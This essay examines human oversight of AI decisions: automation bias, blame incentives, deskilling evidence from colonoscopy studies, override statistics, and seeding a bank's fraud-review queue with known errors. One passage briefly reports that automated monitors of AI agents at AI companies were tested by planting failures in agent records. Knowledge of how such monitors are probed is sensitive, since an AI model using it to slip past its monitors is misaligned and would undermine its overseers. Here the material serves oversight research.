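Experiments can separate automation bias from justified agreement, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. The EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A more accurate machine can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

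The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task". Her description is too pessimistic for a bank clerk who can phone the customer, but it fits a clerk who has only the AI's score and a list of past transactions.

Incentives can stop even a reviewer who has spotted the error. Suppose a clerk thinks the machine is wrong with probability p. If she overrides it, she gets credit R if she is right and blame D if she is wrong, and the override costs her extra effort t. If she agrees with the machine, she gets blame A if it turns out to be wrong. Overriding is in her own interest when

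p·(R + A) > (1 − p)·D + t.

In many offices, nobody praises a reviewer for a correct override or blames her for agreeing with the computer, so R and A are zero. The left-hand side is then zero, and she is better off agreeing even when she is certain the machine is wrong. Some imbalance makes sense at the bank, because a released fraud costs far more than a wrongful freeze, but R and A can't both be zero.

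Targets can have the same effect. In their 2026 framework for effective oversight, Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A clerk can close 60 cases an hour by agreeing with each freeze after one minute, but only ten by spending six minutes on each. The Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices, and the EDPS reports that many staff processed notices without properly reviewing them.

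Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first even when nobody has set them an explicit target. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to favour the company's interests over fairness, even when those interests were only implied. An organisation that wants reviewers to protect customers has to make that part of their job.

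### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who no longer does the work may lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland in 2025. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the clinics introduced it and some after the doctors had grown used to having it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The plausible range for the fall is wide, at about 2 to 10 percentage points.

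Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study did not randomly assign colonoscopies to the two periods, so the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher, advises caution for a similar reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

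A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, done before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
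|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the margins of error include a fall of about five percentage points in both groups, so the trial weakens the Polish finding without refuting it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced ones found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

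Sánchez treats the Polish result as suggestive evidence from a single study, which seems right. An organisation shouldn't assume that its reviewers will lose their skills, but it can test at little cost how well they perform without the machine.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The EDPS lists 12 wrong assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the system, such as the belief that it will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Others concern the reviewer and match five conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight, three about monitoring and two about intervening.

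| What a reviewer needs | A wrong assumption that hides its absence | What the bank can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The right information | Explanations from the system improve oversight | Original records and a call to the customer |
| The ability to notice the error | Automation does not influence human judgement | A first view recorded before seeing the AI's reasons |
| The ability to interpret it | Operators know what to do | Practice on old cases with known answers |
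| The authority and willingness to act | Operators have the authority to decide | No penalty for a reasoned override |
| A workable way to intervene | Operators have suitable means of overriding | Protected time and a simple release procedure |

A reviewer corrects an error only if all five conditions hold. If each holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the reviewer corrects about 59% of errors (0.9⁵). If fear of blame makes the reviewer willing to act in only 10% of cases, that share falls below 7%. Even if the other four conditions always held, it would rise only to 10%, so better screens and more training would help little until the clerks felt safe to act.

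Reviewers can be asked to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. In an online experiment published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These methods led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they simply saw it with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a bank can't rely on its clerks to ask for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests having reviewers decide first when a task isn't urgent. Deciding first takes longer, and a reviewer may cling to a mistaken first view when the machine is right.

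Reviewers need evidence beyond the system's own explanation, because an explanation from the system that made the error is not a second source. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, which the EDPS also describes, the clinicians chose significantly worse when wrong recommendations came with short, easily understood explanations. Other research has found that good explanations can reduce overreliance, so the effect probably depends on whether the explanation gives people something they can check. For example, "First payment to this account, opened nine days ago" points a clerk to a record that could prove the AI wrong, while "Unusual recipient" gives her little to work with.

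The evidence for protecting reviewers' time is mostly indirect. Polish clerks gave lack of time as their main reason for not considering decisions in detail, and time pressure is known to worsen automation bias. A manager could replace the target for cases closed per hour with a maximum daily caseload. Breaks and changes of task can also help clerks stay alert.

**Reviewers should not be penalized for a reasoned override.** The evidence for this also comes from what reviewers say, not from trials, but arithmetic supports it. When the bank's clerks phone customers before releasing payments, about one release in 94 is still a fraud. A clerk who makes 20 releases a day will release about one fraud a week, even if she does everything right. If her manager reprimands her each time, she will soon stop releasing payments. The manager should ask only whether she made the call and recorded a sound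 reason.

Clerks could spend an afternoon each month deciding old cases without the AI's score, then see the right answers. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias. General lessons about AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Nobody has established how much practice preserves a skill, so the bank would have to adjust the amount based on its own results.

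### Why the override rate says so little

A bank that adopts these remedies might check whether they work by counting overrides. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, and the machine is wrong in 50 of each reviewer's cases.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Machine errors corrected, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Right decisions spoiled, out of 950 | 55 | 95 |
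| Share of errors corrected (h) | 90% | 10% |
| Share of right decisions spoiled (f) | 5.8% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 60 | 140 |

A and B both override 10% of decisions. A catches nearly every error, but B overrides 10% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing cases at random.

Even A leaves more wrong decisions than the 50 the machine would have made alone. By the earlier formula for net gain, leaving aside the cost of review, A still helps if the benefit of correcting an error is more than about 1.2 times the harm from spoiling a right decision (55/45). For B, the benefit would have to be more than 19 times the harm.

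It also helps to separate a reviewer's ability to spot errors from their willingness to act. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among irrelevant information. The standard measure of ability in such tasks is

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 2.9 and B has a d′ of zero. Now take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils only 0.5% of right decisions. The d′ is about 2.3, which is not far below A's, although this reviewer corrects fewer than half as many errors. Such a person can tell good decisions from bad ones but hesitates to override. Retraining would address the wrong problem.

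### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

The bank can estimate h by seeding reviewers' real cases with known errors, such as legitimate payments presented as if the AI had frozen them. The estimate is the share of these payments that reviewers release. To estimate f, the bank also needs control cases in which the AI is right, such as known frauds that it froze.

Other fields already test people with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray screens of airport staff, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. The software tells screeners straight away whether they caught or missed the image, so the test also gives them practice. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

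AI companies have not published anything similar for the people who review their agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but that no comparable public test covers the human reviewers behind those monitors.

If the bank puts seeded frauds into the stream of incoming payments, it tests the AI and the clerks together. If it puts them directly into the clerks' queue, it tests only the clerks. The results can differ widely. If the AI freezes 60% of the seeded frauds and the clerks keep 90% of those frozen, the whole process stops only 54%, even though the clerks' own result looks good.

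Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors. The estimate of h is 40%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. A manager also shouldn't use a test of this size to rank individuals. If one clerk catches 20 of 50 and another catches 26, the gap of 12 points is well within the margin of error for a difference, which is about 19 points.

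The bank needs a precise estimate of f because releasing a fraud is so expensive. If clerks release none of n control frauds, the bank can be about 95% confident that f is below 3/n. In the original example, the clerks broke even at an f of 3.7%, so the bank would need to test them on about 80 control frauds, with none released, to show that they were below it. With the improved AI, the break-even point was 0.9%, so the bank would need more than 300. Because the test needs so many frauds, it makes sense to pool the whole team's results.

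The mix of test cases should reflect the harms the bank wants to prevent. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a test made up of obvious errors in small payments would prove little. The bank should include cases of frozen house deposits and wages, and look at the results for each kind of case separately.

### Two objections to seeding

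Seeding takes time away from real customers. Reviewing 300 test cases at six minutes each takes 30 hours of staff time. Spread over 20 working days, that adds 15 cases to the daily 1,000 and raises the average wait from about 7 minutes to about 10, by the earlier queueing formula. The increase is modest, but the team in that example was already close to its limit, so the bank could run the test in quieter weeks or pay for extra hours. It also has to make sure that releasing a test payment moves no real money.

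The other objection is that reviewers learn to spot the tests. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests plausibly overstate detection in real cases, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. At the bank, a clerk who phones the "customer" and reaches a colleague playing the part will know at once that the case is a test. Adapting real past cases, with the recorded result of the original call, makes the tests less conspicuous, though not perfect.

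Seeding also makes errors more common, and Wolfe's experiment suggests that people notice common errors more easily. If the bank tests for one week and then stops, this inflates its estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If it seeds errors all year, the extra alertness may be a real benefit.

The bank can check for both problems by having experienced investigators re-examine a random sample of real cases without seeing the first decision. If clerks catch 80% of seeded errors but only 50% of the errors the investigators find, the seeded cases are either too easy or too recognisable. The investigators will make mistakes too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The bank should tell staff that the programme exists and use the results to fix working conditions before using them to judge anyone, so that the test doesn't give staff another reason to fear being wrong.

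### What to log and how to respond

Before it collects any data, the bank should write down who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other.

For each case, the log then needs to record:

- the AI's decision, the version of the software, and exactly what the reviewer saw
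- the reviewer's first view, and whether it came before the AI's reasons
- the records the reviewer opened and any outside check, such as a phone call
- the final decision and the fact that justified it
- the times when the AI decided, the reviewer opened the case, the reviewer decided, and the decision took effect
- any instruction from a manager to change the decision
- the eventual outcome, including the result of any complaint or re-examination
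- whether it was a test case, in a field that reviewers cannot see

A log needs the reviewer's first view as well as her final decision to show why she left an error in place. If a clerk first judged a payment legitimate, learned nothing new and then left it frozen, something about the machine or the workplace changed her mind. If her first view was also wrong, she probably lacked skill or information.

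| Reading | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High h and low f | Reviewers add value | More authority, such as higher limits for releases by one clerk |
| Low h and low f, but good first views | Fear, workload or deference | Keep the authority and fix the working conditions |
| h about equal to f | Reviewers can't tell when the machine is wrong | Less authority until retraining or better evidence improves the results |
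| High h and high f | Reviewers override too readily | Require a new fact for each override |
| Results without the machine are falling | Loss of skill | Retraining and more regular practice |
| Good results that arrive too late | Queues or slow procedures | More staff or a faster release |

The bank should hold off on these responses until the results clearly exceed the margin of error, unless a single missed case reveals a serious danger. A clerk who can't reliably decide when to release large payments could still keep the authority to halt them or pass them to an investigator. The bank must repeat the test whenever it changes the AI, because a new version may make errors that staff have never seen.

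Suppose the clerks release 20 of 50 seeded legitimate payments and none of 100 control frauds. Their first views were right for 38 of the 50, so they recognised most of the wrongful freezes but left many in place. The bank drops its target for cases closed per hour and tells supervisors to stop questioning releases that follow a proper call. Three months later, the clerks release 34 of a new set of 50. The rise of 28 percentage points is larger than the margin of error of about 19, so it is probably real. The bank should also retest the clerks on control frauds, because clerks who have become more willing to release honest payments may also release more dishonest ones.
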